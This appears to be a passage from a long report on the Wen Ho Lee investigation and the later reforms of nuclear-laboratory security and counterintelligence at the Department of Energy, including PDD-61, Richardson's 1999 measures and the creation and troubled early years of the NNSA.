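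At first the FBI wanted Lee to keep his access to secrets so he would not realize he was under investigation. On August 12, 1997, FBI Director Louis Freeh told DOE that this reason no longer applied, and he repeated the message to Energy Secretary Federico Peña in October. DOE did nothing until December 1998. In the 16 months after Freeh's first message, Lee could enter a vault with 50,000 classified documents and use X Division's classified computers, and the FBI had no surveillance on him. Officials had also misjudged the risk because they based their assessment on the work he was supposed to be doing. The Department of Justice review stressed that he could do great damage from his own workstation without entering the vault.

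When DOE finally acted, it gave Lee a chance to destroy the evidence. On December 23, 1998, Curran, DOE's head of counterintelligence, had a contractor give Lee a polygraph test, and DOE suspended Lee's access the same day. The contractor's examiners reported that Lee had passed, but later reviewers could not support that result. Nobody was watching Lee when he tried to get back into X Division that night and again at 3:31 the next morning, and he had made nearly 20 attempts by February 10. He later said that the tapes had been in his office on the day of the test.

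Lee also got his computer account back by calling the help desk, and began deleting files. On January 22, 1999, he called again to ask how to make deleted files disappear immediately. The same day, the head of the FBI's Albuquerque office wrote that Lee did not appear to be the source of the W-88 leak. That may well have been correct, but because the FBI was focused on the leak, it nearly missed what Lee had done.

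### From the dismissal to the apology

The case sped up in March 1999, when the New York Times was about to publish a story about it. On March 5 Lee agreed to let the FBI search his office. Two days later, an agent reminded him that the government had electrocuted Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who had refused to cooperate in an atomic espionage case. Los Alamos fired him on March 8. About two weeks later, investigators found a page in his office listing the files he had moved.

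By June the government knew about the tapes, and prosecutors had ruled out the most serious espionage charge. On the morning of December 10, Lee's lawyer offered to have him take a polygraph test about what had happened to the tapes. The government arrested Lee that day on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information. Some counts required proof that he had intended to harm the United States.

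Prosecutors argued that Lee was too dangerous to release because he might tell someone where the tapes were. They suggested that even a phrase such as "Uncle Wen says hello" could be a signal. Judge James Parker denied bail, and Lee spent nine months in solitary confinement. He could see his family for an hour a week while FBI agents listened. Guards put him in handcuffs, waist chains and leg irons when he left his cell, and until July 2000 he had to wear them even during exercise. The senators doubted that all this was necessary, since the government had not tried to monitor his communications in the months between discovering the tapes and arresting him.

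The prosecution's case weakened in August 2000. The FBI's lead agent had to correct his testimony, including his claim about what Lee had told a colleague when asking to use a computer. After hearing the defense's experts, Parker ordered Lee's release, but an appeals court put the order on hold.

On September 13 Lee pleaded guilty to a single count. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000), he admitted using an unsecured computer to copy a national defense document onto a tape that he knew he was not allowed to have outside X Division. The court sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served. Lee also swore that he had never intended to give the tapes to anyone, and agreed to ten days of questioning under oath.

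Judge Parker apologized to Lee for the "unfair" way the executive branch had held him (quoted in ABC News, *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea*). He also said Lee had committed a serious crime and deserved punishment, but that his punishment had been harsh (The New York Times, *Statement of Judge In Los Alamos Case*, 2000). The next day, Attorney General Janet Reno said she felt "very comfortable" with the government's decisions (Department of Justice, *Attorney General Janet Reno's Weekly News Briefing*, 2000).

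Apart from the felony conviction, the government got roughly what Lee's lawyer had offered on the day of the arrest, nine months earlier. If finding the tapes was as urgent as prosecutors said, they should have taken that offer seriously.

### Did investigators choose Lee because he was Chinese American?

Lee's lawyers argued that investigators had singled him out because of his ethnicity. Their main witness was Robert Vrooman, the head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos from 1987 to 1998, who swore that DOE had ignored white employees with similar backgrounds and foreign contacts. The lawyers also cited the FBI's application to search Lee's home, in which an agent wrote that Chinese intelligence "virtually always" targets overseas ethnic Chinese. The World Socialist Web Site (2001), a left-wing outlet, quoted a 1995 DOE plan to begin the inquiry with US citizens "of Chinese heritage."

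In the Department of Justice review, federal prosecutor Bellows rejected the accusation that DOE's inquiry was racially biased, finding no evidence of bias. *Lee Not Targeted Due to Race, According to Attorney General's Review* (Gehrke, 2001) reports that this conclusion contradicted earlier claims from within the government. Cecilia Chang, one of Lee's supporters, said that a review by a federal prosecutor could not be objective (Fox News, *Supporters of Wen Ho Lee Blast Federal Report*).

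The senators agreed with Bellows. They noted that DOE's list of suspects included white people, and that Vrooman had once named Lee as a possible suspect. DOE had also disciplined Vrooman for failing to remove Lee's access, and he could not point to any document that supported his claim. The senators argued that China was the one selecting people by ethnicity, and that the FBI was only following China's methods. They wrote that saying China tries to recruit Chinese Americans is different from saying Chinese Americans are more likely to spy.

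This distinction matters when judging the investigators' motives, but it matters less to the people they investigate. If agents look first at Chinese Americans because China does, most of their suspects will be Chinese American, even when the leak came from someone else. Lee's false statements and unreported contacts were good reasons to investigate him, especially about computer codes, but they were not good evidence that he had leaked the W-88 design and did not justify neglecting everyone else who could have done so.

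No court decided whether Lee had been singled out for his ethnicity. He pleaded guilty shortly before the government would have had to give Parker a large amount of material on selective prosecution. DOE's review of ethnic bias found that the department needed to improve its sensitivity. In April 2001 its inspector general reported that the security procedures he had examined did not support complaints of unfair treatment based on national origin. But reviewing procedures doesn't show how many Asian American scientists left the laboratories or decided not to apply, the kind of loss Panofsky had feared.

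The narrow search also helped whoever had actually leaked the warhead secrets. According to the Cox Committee, nobody had begun investigating the losses on the other warheads as of January 3, 1999, when the suspected leaks were at least ten years old.

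## How long did the first reforms take to reach the laboratories?

On February 11, 1998, before anyone had looked inside Wen Ho Lee's computer, President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 61 (PDD-61), an order to rebuild DOE's counterintelligence. The laboratories received DOE's plan for carrying it out 386 days later, on March 4, 1999, the day before Lee let the FBI search his office. Officials recorded enough dates in between to show where most of the time went.

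### More than six months to get a signature

DOE briefed Sandy Berger, then the deputy national security advisor, on suspected Chinese thefts as early as April 1996. The Rudman panel of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board doubted that this briefing gave him enough reason to seek a presidential order. In April 1997, FBI Director Louis Freeh gave Energy Secretary Federico Peña a highly critical assessment of DOE's counterintelligence. By July, Freeh and the CIA director were seriously concerned that DOE had not begun to act on it.

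In late July 1997 DOE officials gave Berger, by then National Security Advisor, a much fuller briefing. He asked the CIA for an independent assessment of China's nuclear program and asked the National Counterintelligence Policy Board, a group of senior officials from the FBI, the CIA and other agencies, to review DOE's defenses. In September the board reported that people had been documenting serious problems at DOE for at least ten years and that DOE had acted on few of their recommendations. It added 25 recommendations of its own and proposed that the President order the changes himself.

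Freeh and the CIA director met Peña on October 15, and they agreed to prepare a presidential directive. Several officials involved thought that DOE's staff would ignore an order from their own Secretary, but that "if the President spoke, the bureaucracy might at least listen."

The drafting took another 119 days. Officials fought over whether the heads of intelligence and counterintelligence should report directly to the Secretary, and over who should supervise the counterintelligence officers at the laboratories. The Rudman panel thought much of this was officials defending authority they had won in earlier fights. It considered the total of about six and a half months normal for a presidential directive, but too slow for a matter this serious. It also doubted that the directive would have survived without the policy board, which had existed only since 1994.

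### Where the 386 days went

The panel's report and later congressional testimony by Curran, DOE's new head of counterintelligence, supply the dates below.

| Step | Date | Days since previous step | What took the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinton signs PDD-61 | February 11, 1998 | | |
| Curran starts work at DOE | April 1, 1998 | 49 | Bringing in a director from the FBI |
| Curran delivers his study | July 1, 1998 | 91 | The 90 days that PDD-61 allowed |
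| The Secretary sends an action plan to the White House | November 13, 1998 | 135 | A change of Secretary, then further review |
| Curran's office finishes a detailed plan | February 3, 1999 | 82 | Work that was due in 45 days |
| DOE issues the plan to the laboratories | March 4, 1999 | 29 | Approval at headquarters |

The longest gap came after Curran had finished his study. Peña resigned on June 30, 1998, the day before the study arrived. The Cox Committee's *PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information* notes that the Secretary had 30 days to respond and attributes the delay to the change of Secretary. But that change accounts for only the 48 days before Bill Richardson took office on August 18. He then needed another 87 days to send the White House a plan. The Rudman panel accepted that a new Secretary would want some time but called the wait of more than four months unacceptable.

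Some of the resistance is hard to date. The panel described severe disagreements after the signing over whether the program should cover all of DOE's laboratories or only those doing weapons work, and over how widely to use polygraph tests. Some DOE officials refused to help, saying simply that it wouldn't work. DOE accepted the polygraph program only after Berger and the CIA director personally intervened. Officials at the Office of Management and Budget, part of the President's own executive office, also repeatedly resisted paying for the reforms, and some of them lectured colleagues on how unimportant counterintelligence at DOE was.

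The 386-day figure somewhat exaggerates how long the laboratories waited. Curran's office was already carrying out many of the recommendations while it wrote the plan, and the laboratory directors had agreed to the plan at a meeting with Richardson in December 1998. But receiving the plan did not put every reform in place. Fourteen months after Clinton ordered DOE to write counterintelligence goals and performance measures into its laboratory contracts, the Los Alamos and Livermore contracts still had none.

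Officials' progress figures are hard to interpret. In *Energy Secretary Richardson May 25 Remarks on Cox Report* (1999), Richardson said 85 percent of "key reforms" were complete. Five months later, Curran gave a figure of about 75 percent at a House subcommittee hearing, published in the House Committee on Commerce's *The State of Security at the Department of Energy's Nuclear Weapon Laboratories* (2000). The two men were probably counting different things. Curran had made 46 recommendations and sorted them by importance. DOE had carried out almost 95 percent of the 24 most critical, but only 50 to 60 percent of the rest.

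Christopher Cox, who sat on the subcommittee, objected that some recommendations were worded so that the Secretary could count them as done once he issued an order in Washington, even if nothing had changed at a laboratory.

The polygraph program was among the slowest reforms. By late October 1999, more than 20 months after Clinton signed the directive, DOE had tested about 85 people, most of them counterintelligence staff and none of them laboratory scientists. The law was partly responsible for the delay. Because the scientists worked for contractors, DOE could not require them to take the test until it had held public hearings, answered the comments and published a formal rule. Curran expected to begin testing them in December.

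### What PDD-61 changed

According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), DOE had scattered its counterintelligence work across program offices before 1998. Curran found seven full-time federal employees at headquarters and a few untrained officers in the field. The field officers answered to the management of their own laboratories and received no common direction from headquarters.

The White House's *Presidential Decision Directive No. 61* (1998), an unclassified summary of the order, says a senior FBI executive would run an independent counterintelligence office, with direct access to the Secretary, the CIA director and the FBI director. Laboratory directors would answer to the Secretary for counterintelligence at their sites. Each laboratory's counterintelligence officers would have direct access to its director and would also report to the new office in Washington. DOE's field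 offices lost their role in overseeing this work.

Richardson's action plan went further by having DOE pay for the counterintelligence posts itself. The officers then worked for the government rather than the contractor, so an officer who found something embarrassing to a laboratory had a boss outside it. Curran filled the senior posts at five laboratories with retired FBI agents.

These reporting lines would not have solved every problem in the Lee case, because an officer who reports directly to Washington can't pass on a software alert he hasn't seen.

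From 1988 through 1996, DOE spent less than $3 million a year on counterintelligence. The counterintelligence budget rose to $7.6 million in fiscal year 1998, $15.6 million in 1999 and $39.2 million in 2000, when it included $8 million for computer-related work. By October 1999 Curran had a staff of 130. Even the 2000 budget was only about 5 percent of the more than $800 million that DOE was supposed to be spending each year on security for its nuclear weapons work. DOE also did not always spend what it budgeted. The Rudman panel found that in fiscal year 1997 it had spent only $2.3 million of the $3.7 million set aside for counterintelligence.

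One of Curran's less conspicuous changes may have been the best suited to preventing the kind of losses already known. He assigned an officer to a team of DOE specialists on highly enriched uranium, to brief them before trips and question them afterward. By Curran's account, the team came to trust him and discussed sensitive matters with him. Curran then assigned officers to other groups that dealt with Russian and Chinese scientists. A colleague who knows what foreign scientists are likely to ask has a better chance than a guard or a firewall of stopping someone like Peter Lee from saying too much.

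### Richardson's measures of 1999

PDD-61 dealt with foreign spies. After the Lee case became public in March 1999, Richardson moved much faster to reform computer security and the chain of command.

On April 2 Richardson halted all classified computing at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. In CBS News' *Classified Computers Shut Down*, a DOE spokesman described the halt as part of a general effort to improve computer security. Richardson gave the Senate a more specific reason in June, testifying in *Statement of Secretary Bill Richardson* (1999) that he had ordered the halt after learning of the "serious computer transfer issue at Los Alamos," meaning the weapons codes that had been found on an unclassified system.

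The stand-down lasted two weeks. *Statement by Secretary of Energy Bill Richardson* (1999), issued on April 28, lists what changed during that time. The laboratories had installed hardware barriers, including tamper-proof seals over hard drives, to stop people from moving data between classified and unclassified machines in the same work area. Taking an unclassified file off a classified computer now required authorization from two people. The laboratories had also tightened need-to-know controls, and they had until the end of that week to start scanning unclassified files and outgoing email for secrets.

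Two weeks was very quick, given that inspectors had been complaining about the separation of the Los Alamos networks since 1988. Stopping classified computing probably helped. While it continued, a laboratory could put off a security upgrade without delaying its research, but during the stand-down each day of delay kept its weapons scientists off their computers.

Richardson then reorganized DOE itself. On April 21 he gave each of its 11 field offices a single headquarters office to report to. On May 11 he created the Office of Security and Emergency Operations, which took over security policy for the whole department and reported directly to him. In June he recruited Eugene Habiger, a retired four-star general who had commanded US nuclear forces, to run it.

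Richardson also moved DOE's internal inspectors, under Glenn Podonsky, into an office that reported directly to him, because he did not want the officials who ran the weapons program to supervise the people checking its security. To explain why, he told the senators that if the leaders of the committee overseeing DOE had been his employees, he would have enjoyed it, because there would have been no hearings he did not support.

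All managers and employees of the three weapons laboratories had to spend June 21 and 22 on security training. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported Richardson's account of one employee who objected because he worked on fusion and handled nothing classified. The laboratory director apparently told him that he could take part or lose his job. In July Richardson ordered another stand-down, this time across the whole department. According to the Department of Energy (1999), this stand-down would proceed in phases because the laboratories' work varied too much for a single security plan.

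### Were the secrets safe?

After the Cox report came out in May 1999, Richardson assured the public that "our nation's nuclear secrets are, today, safe and secure." According to Arms Control Today, the Rudman panel criticized him for overstating his success.

He had some reason to be confident. The Cox Committee had finished its classified report in January, before DOE issued the plan to the laboratories and before the stand-down, and he called its findings on DOE security outdated. The Rudman panel praised his energy and agreed with many of his changes. But after visiting the laboratories that spring, the panel reported in June that an employee could still copy nuclear weapons secrets onto a tape, pocket it and walk out.

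This is consistent with Richardson's list of repairs. The barriers he described stopped people from moving files from a classified machine to an unclassified one nearby, but not from copying them onto a tape in the classified machine's own drive, as Wen Ho Lee had done in 1997. The panel pointed out that DOE had an $18 billion annual budget, so a lack of money could hardly be the reason.

Officials at DOE and other agencies told the panel about other lapses in the weeks before it reported. One laboratory that had orders to monitor its outgoing email for secrets checked the messages but not their attachments. At another site, a safe containing restricted data was found unlocked in an area that foreign visitors often used. Guards had not checked the safe since August 1998. A mid-level official reportedly implied that this was not a real lapse, because anyone opening the door would have to jiggle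 the lock. Some foreign citizens living outside one laboratory could dial in to its unclassified networks, and the laboratory did not monitor what they did.

Officials also strongly resisted the stand-down, and when it was time to switch the computers back on, several of them fought over who would have the final say.

The panel concluded that DOE was "incapable of reforming itself" in a lasting way, even under an active Secretary. It thought that Richardson's successor, not having lived through the scandal, would probably care less, and that the permanent staff could undo Richardson's reforms. It also faulted the design of the new security office, because Habiger could not issue a policy without the approval of a new council on which he had no seat. Most of the council's members were the program managers whose work his policies would affect. The panel wanted Congress to put the weapons laboratories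 under a new agency, a change Richardson opposed.

DOE's past conduct strongly supports this verdict. The department had let earlier reforms lapse and had been slow to carry out even a presidential order. The evidence about its future is weaker, because in June 1999 most of Richardson's measures were less than three months old, too new to show whether they would last. Some outsiders thought DOE's conduct was ordinary for a large bureaucracy. In Nextgov's *Report berates DOE lab security*, the former CIA analyst Allen Thomson recalled that the CIA had taken about a year to remove highly classified documents from a search system after they began appearing there by mistake. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists said that security in government is often "failure-driven instead of threat-driven."

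### What the inspectors found

Podonsky's inspectors visited all three laboratories in 1999, and he presented the results to the House subcommittee on October 26. The inspectors rated Los Alamos satisfactory and Livermore and Sandia marginal, the rating between satisfactory and unsatisfactory. A marginal rating meant that a laboratory needed prompt improvement but that its secrets were not in immediate danger.

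Los Alamos, the laboratory at the center of the scandal, did best. It had probably been under the most pressure to improve, and it also had three more months than Livermore to do so, because the inspectors visited Livermore in May and Los Alamos in August.

All three laboratories protected their classified computers reasonably well against hackers, but their unclassified systems, which held sensitive research data and medical records, were weak. Fred Upton, the subcommittee's chairman, said inspectors at two of the laboratories had found a way into the closed network from the internet. Once inside, a user could move between databases and collect passwords. Hundreds of foreign citizens had authorized accounts on these systems.

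DOE's own rules were part of the problem. DOE had never set minimum standards for passwords, so some systems used common names as passwords and others had none. Upton complained that his committee, which did no classified computing, had stricter rules. DOE's policy on foreign visitors seemed to cover only people on site, so Livermore had not applied it to those who logged in remotely. The inspectors stopped that practice, but in October DOE still had no policy on it.

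Podonsky compared these results with those from the 1980s, when his office's inspectors often found "gaping holes." The faults they found in 1999 usually affected only one of several layers of protection. He worked for Richardson and praised him warmly, which is a reason for some caution, but he also gave two of the three laboratories a middling grade. His findings are consistent with both Richardson's assurance and the Rudman panel's warning, because weapons secrets were fairly safe from a stranger on the internet but much less safe from an employee with a tape drive.

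The inspections also showed that a laboratory could fix an old problem quickly when it wanted to. Inspectors had first told Los Alamos more than five years earlier that it was not properly protecting classified weapons parts. Los Alamos agreed to plans to correct this, but inspectors found the situation essentially unchanged in 1997 and saw the same problems in 1998. After the scandal broke, the laboratory made major progress in about six months. It also installed an effective firewall, which its managers had resisted as inconvenient.

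Upton asked why the laboratory had faced no penalty for years of inaction. DOE had rated the laboratory's security generously, and those ratings had even increased its senior managers' bonuses. Upton did not expect lasting reform until laboratories lost money for failing inspections.

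## What did creating the NNSA change?

On October 5, 1999, three weeks before Upton's hearing, President Clinton signed a law that removed the weapons laboratories from the authority of most DOE officials. It created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency inside DOE with its own head, lawyers, security chief and counterintelligence chief. Congress wanted one person it could hold responsible for the laboratories, and the law provided one, but DOE and NNSA spent years arguing over how much authority that person had.

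### Nine security offices for one laboratory

The Rudman panel's best example of the problem was Sandia, which answered to nine DOE security organizations until Richardson's changes in 1999. Sandia's contract also had several layers of oversight. A local office of about 55 federal employees reported to the Albuquerque field office, which had about 1,300. Albuquerque was one of 11 field offices, which had about 6,000 staff in total. Several headquarters offices also monitored Sandia's contracts. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the laboratories often received contradictory orders from these overseers. Senior DOE officials usually answered "It depends" when the panel asked whom they reported to.

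So many offices shared responsibility that each could assume another was dealing with a problem, and nobody could say afterward whose job it had been.

The panel wanted DOE to copy the National Reconnaissance Office, the semi-autonomous Defense Department agency that buys and operates US spy satellites. Like DOE, the office relies on contractors. About 250 contract officers managed its more than 1,000 contracts, worth tens of billions of dollars in total, and it usually stationed only one or two people at even its largest contractors.

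At the National Reconnaissance Office, the security chief set policy and checked that people followed it, but every manager from the director down was responsible for carrying it out. Security officers took part in management decisions, with the same vote as satellite program managers. They also built security costs into program budgets during planning. A contractor that fell short could lose its performance fee, the kind of penalty Upton wanted for the laboratories. A senior CIA official told the panel that the office's security system was the best in the government.

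The staffing comparison somewhat overstates the satellite agency's advantage, because DOE's field offices also oversaw energy research and environmental cleanup. The panel acknowledged that satellite contractors and weapons laboratories do different work, and satellite builders have less need to host foreign scientists or publish research. The National Reconnaissance Office also belonged to a department where secrecy was routine. Its success was good evidence for making managers responsible for security, but much weaker evidence that a semi-autonomous agency would work inside DOE.

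### Where to put the laboratories

Congress had four main choices. It could leave the laboratories where they were and rely on Richardson's reforms. It could put them in a semi-autonomous agency within DOE, whose head would answer only to the Secretary. It could create an independent agency that answered to the President, as NASA does. Or it could move the laboratories to the Defense Department.

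The Rudman panel rejected the first choice because it did not believe DOE could reform itself. After long debate, it decided that either a semi-autonomous or an independent agency could work. Either way, the new agency would cut its ties to DOE's field offices and keep only a small liaison staff at each laboratory. The panel firmly opposed moving the laboratories to the Defense Department, which already had several semi-autonomous agencies. It also thought the country had been right to put weapons design under civilian control.

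*Improving Security at the Department of Energy's Weapons Labs* (Utt, 1999), published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued for putting the weapons labs under the Defense Department, where protecting top-secret material was everyday work. Former Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary had defended the existing separation in 1995, saying that the people who certify a weapon's safety should be independent of those who might rush to deploy it. Utt called her argument absurd, because only the President can order a nuclear strike and the military has every reason to want safe weapons. His reply is a good answer to fears of a hasty attack, but it is weaker on certification, since a military service waiting for a weapon may be too willing to accept a doubtful test.

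Senators Pete Domenici and Jon Kyl proposed the semi-autonomous agency as a compromise. Utt quotes testimony from two experts on government who had already warned Congress about the idea. Donald Kettl, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, said that it was based on a misdiagnosis of the problem and could make it worse, because it would not strengthen DOE's links to its field operations or change its culture. GAO's Victor Rezendes called this and similar proposals "a piecemeal approach" that did not address DOE's broader structural problems.

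### Who could give orders under the new law

Congress created NNSA in Title XXXII of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2000. The Department of Energy's *National Nuclear Security Administration Act* (2024), an official text with later amendments, describes NNSA as a "separately organized agency" within DOE. The President appoints its Administrator with the Senate's consent. The Administrator is also a DOE under secretary and runs the weapons program, including its budget, contracts, staff and security.

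The most unusual provision limits which DOE officials can give orders to NNSA employees. According to OpenJurist's *50 USC 2410*, these employees answer only to the Administrator, the Administrator's chosen deputies within NNSA, and the Secretary acting through the Administrator. A similar rule covers the contractors' employees, including the laboratories' scientists. A DOE security chief who wanted Los Alamos to change its locks would therefore have to persuade the Secretary to order it through the Administrator.

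But NNSA did not become independent. The Secretary still sets its policy and can send other DOE officials to review its work, although those officials can only make recommendations. The Administrator can write separate policies for NNSA unless the Secretary disapproves them.

The law also gave NNSA its own chiefs of security and counterintelligence. It kept DOE's counterintelligence office and made that office's director responsible for counterintelligence policy at all DOE facilities. NNSA's laboratories are DOE facilities, so two officials could claim legal responsibility for counterintelligence there.

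A less noticed provision more directly addressed the old habit of leaving known faults unfixed. It requires the director of every DOE national laboratory to certify in writing each year whether the laboratory fully complies with DOE's security requirements, which makes one person responsible for a statement that inspectors can check. A director who cannot certify full compliance must supply a schedule for fixing the problems.

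Congress left out one of the panel's remedies for rapid turnover. The panel had wanted the agency's head to serve at least five years, on a schedule that did not coincide with changes of administration. The law required the Administrator to have experience in national security and management, as the panel had recommended, but it set no minimum term.

### Clinton's signing statement

Richardson changed his position several times, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Approves DOE Reorganization; Clinton Leaves Control With Energy Secretary*. He first opposed creating the NNSA, then endorsed it in July 1999 after negotiating with the Senate for more DOE control. When a House-Senate conference made the NNSA more independent, he threatened to recommend a veto. He backed down after the White House indicated that Clinton was unlikely to veto a bill that had strong bipartisan support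 and included a popular military pay raise.

Clinton signed the bill but tried to limit its effect. In his *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2000* (1999), he objected that the Secretary would still be accountable for the weapons program without full authority over it. He also thought a second counterintelligence office would blur the lines of authority that PDD-61 had drawn the year before. More than 40 state attorneys general had complained that the law cast doubt on the weapons complex's duty to obey environmental laws.

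Clinton ordered Richardson to perform the Administrator's duties himself "until further notice," and to use his authority to give DOE officials second jobs in NNSA. This practice, known as dual-hatting, offered a way around the new rule against DOE officials giving orders to NNSA staff, since officials who also held NNSA posts could give those orders. Clinton also indicated that he would not nominate an Administrator until Congress had amended the law.

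Members of Congress were furious. Domenici called the statement "an absolute frontal attack." Floyd Spence, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, warned Clinton that it would strengthen support for removing the weapons program from DOE altogether. The Federalist Society's *Clinton to Nullify Provisions of National Security Law* (1999), a newsletter article from a conservative legal group, said Clinton had announced he would not comply with parts of the law. This overstated his position, since his orders on dual-hatting applied only "to the extent permissible by law." But he was plainly trying to undo the separation Congress had just voted for.

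DOE followed his instructions. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2007) reports that DOE's plan for setting up the agency, dated January 1, 2000, gave DOE officials almost every important NNSA post that the law had created. DOE's general counsel and counterintelligence chief, for example, were also to hold the same jobs at NNSA.

NNSA opened on March 1, 2000, without a permanent head. The Senate confirmed General John Gordon as its first Administrator 105 days later, on June 14. That afternoon, at a House Armed Services Committee hearing on a new security lapse at Los Alamos, Spence accused DOE of "legal obfuscation and evasion" in carrying out the law (*Security Failures at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, 2000).

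After criticism of dual-hatting, Richardson appointed separate people to the NNSA posts, and Congress amended the law to forbid officials from holding jobs in both the NNSA and the rest of the Energy Department. The need for an amendment suggests that the original law had left a gap.

Clinton was right that two counterintelligence offices would cause trouble. But his solution would have left the laboratories under largely the same DOE officials, and the department had already been slow to obey his order on counterintelligence.

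### What GAO found after seven years

Congress had wanted to fix "chronic, well-documented problems with security and management," according to one of the law's drafters, quoted in a 2007 House hearing transcript on govinfo. The hearing was about GAO's January 2007 review, which found that NNSA had fixed some of these problems but inherited or created others.

GAO first checked whether a similar arrangement had worked elsewhere. The Rudman panel had suggested models for a semi-autonomous NNSA, including the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Commerce Department's National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Officials at both agencies told GAO that they were not separately organized within their departments. NOAA's budget and personnel offices, for example, had to accept the Commerce Department's final decisions. Former DOE and NNSA leaders said they had found no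 example to follow and had relied on their own judgment.

Almost seven years after NNSA opened, it and DOE still had no general procedures for working together. DOE's lawyers thought NNSA should get no special treatment, although Congress had allowed NNSA's Administrator to write separate policies. According to officials at both agencies, DOE had since 2004 blocked NNSA's attempts to issue its own contracting rules. A draft order dividing work between their chief information officers had been pending since September 2004, and contractors were still receiving requests for data from both.

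The laboratories still sometimes got contradictory security instructions. Sandia had fewer overseers than before, but their rules for disposing of electronic storage media conflicted. NNSA's security office told contractors to demagnetize the media before throwing them away, while a DOE manual required contractors to destroy them physically. Sandia asked the local NNSA manager for an exemption from DOE's rule and got it. DOE's inspectors then found that nobody had fully evaluated the risks of the alternative, and Sandia went back to physical destruction.

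NNSA was also slow to build a capable security staff. Four people held its top security job in seven years, often on an acting basis. The second also ran NNSA's facilities office, an arrangement the then-Administrator later regretted because it had made security less prominent. The third kept only a small staff and left almost all headquarters oversight to DOE's inspectors, who visited each site about every 18 months and had no authority over the sites' daily work.

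In fiscal year 2005, NNSA's site office at Los Alamos, which oversaw the laboratory's contractor, had 9 of the 18 security employees it needed. The site offices at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia could not find records of how many people they had needed in most earlier years. By the end of fiscal year 2004, NNSA had cut its federal workforce by about 17 percent without first working out which skills it needed.

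The agency's defenders could point to real improvements. In December 2002 NNSA abolished its three operations offices in New Mexico, Nevada and California, removing the layer of management that the Rudman panel had criticized most. GAO found in 2004 that the reorganization had made lines of authority clearer and improved communication. By 2007 the security chief reported directly to the Administrator, met regularly with the sites' security directors, and was setting up an office to track whether contractors fixed known faults. In the previous two years, NNSA had also replaced the federal security directors at Los Alamos, the Nevada Test Site and Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee. NNSA told GAO that it considered itself a success but still had considerable work to do.

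DOE's independent inspectors gave fewer satisfactory ratings after NNSA opened than before. But the government had tightened physical security requirements after the September 11, 2001 attacks, so the decline does not prove that NNSA made security worse.

### Two counterintelligence offices become one

The split in counterintelligence went worst. DOE's office concentrated on investigating incidents, while NNSA's wanted to do more to prevent them. The two offices shared a headquarters staff, but DOE paid the staff and wrote their performance ratings, so NNSA officials felt less able to assign them work.

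In August 2005, NNSA's counterintelligence chief asked her DOE counterpart to consider moving resources to sites where spies could do the most damage, such as those holding nuclear weapons secrets. She had received no answer by November 2006. After waiting almost a year for DOE to agree to a joint policy on security files and information sharing, NNSA issued its own on August 12, 2005. DOE's counterintelligence office demanded that NNSA withdraw the policy, but adopted it eight months later.

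The confusion also affected people outside the two offices. In mid-2005 a hacker stole the names and Social Security numbers of 1,502 people who worked for NNSA from an unclassified computer system. Nobody told them until June 2006, after officials had acknowledged the theft at a congressional hearing. DOE's inspector general gave several reasons for the slow response and recommended clarifying which counterintelligence officials were responsible for what.

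In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2007, Congress reversed the split by allowing DOE to close NNSA's counterintelligence office and take over its staff. The staff were to return to NNSA on September 30, 2010. DOE had already combined its intelligence and counterintelligence offices, which PDD-61 had separated. The lawmakers who negotiated the final bill noted that DOE had this same structure when its worst counterintelligence problems occurred. They agreed to the change reluctantly and were not convinced that DOE had ever faithfully carried out the original plan.

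DOE's leaders under two successive Secretaries blamed the structure Congress had designed. They had a good case, since the law had given two officials overlapping duties. But DOE also controlled the shared staff and often failed to answer NNSA's proposals, so the arrangement was never fairly tested.

### Did the agency need more independence or less?

Some critics agreed that the arrangement was not working but recommended opposite solutions. In January 2006 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, complained that DOE was still micromanaging NNSA. The task force wanted an independent National Nuclear Weapons Agency that would report to the President through a board of cabinet secretaries.

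The former officials whom GAO interviewed generally opposed separating NNSA from DOE. NNSA's second Administrator thought the two organizations were so entangled that separating them would not be worthwhile. For example, NNSA had only 35 lawyers and relied on DOE's 277 for much of its legal work. Another former official thought Congress should either make NNSA fully independent or fold it back into DOE.

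In 2014 a panel created by Congress concluded that the NNSA reform, as the government had carried it out, had failed. The panel, led by former Lockheed Martin head Norman Augustine and retired Admiral Richard Mies, recommended bringing the weapons program back under the Secretary of Energy's direct leadership. It wanted Congress to make the Secretary clearly responsible for nuclear weapons, with a strong director underneath to run the program. The panel thought more independence would cut the program off from the support of a cabinet secretary.

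NNSA added a layer of management, but it also removed one when it closed its operations offices. A stronger criticism than the added layer is that Congress separated NNSA from the rest of the department without saying clearly enough who would decide disputes between them. A Secretary who wanted the arrangement to work could have settled many of these disputes by issuing procedures. Richardson, who was Secretary when NNSA opened, had opposed the law, and his successors left much of the work undone.

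Congress has kept NNSA's basic design but changed many of the details. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2000*, which incorporates amendments up to December 18, 2025, still contains the NNSA Act, so the agency entered 2026 with its own legal charter. The original law required NNSA to operate in ways that protected the environment, health and safety, and the defense act for fiscal year 2014 added security to that list of principles. The act for fiscal year 2024 made the Administrator explicitly responsible for cybersecurity.

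The text that the Department of Energy published in 2024 also keeps the overlap in counterintelligence. The Administrator is responsible for NNSA's counterintelligence, while a DOE director who reports to the Secretary sets counterintelligence policy for the whole department, including the weapons laboratories.

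## Why did classified media keep going missing after the reforms?

On the day the Senate confirmed Gordon, the House Armed Services Committee was asking how Los Alamos had lost two hard drives containing nuclear secrets. Over the next six years, the laboratory had two more scandals over classified removable electronic media (CREM), the disks, tapes and portable drives that hold classified data. Employees could still put a disk in a pocket, and Los Alamos at one point had more than 80,000 pieces of CREM to track.

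### The hard drives behind the photocopier

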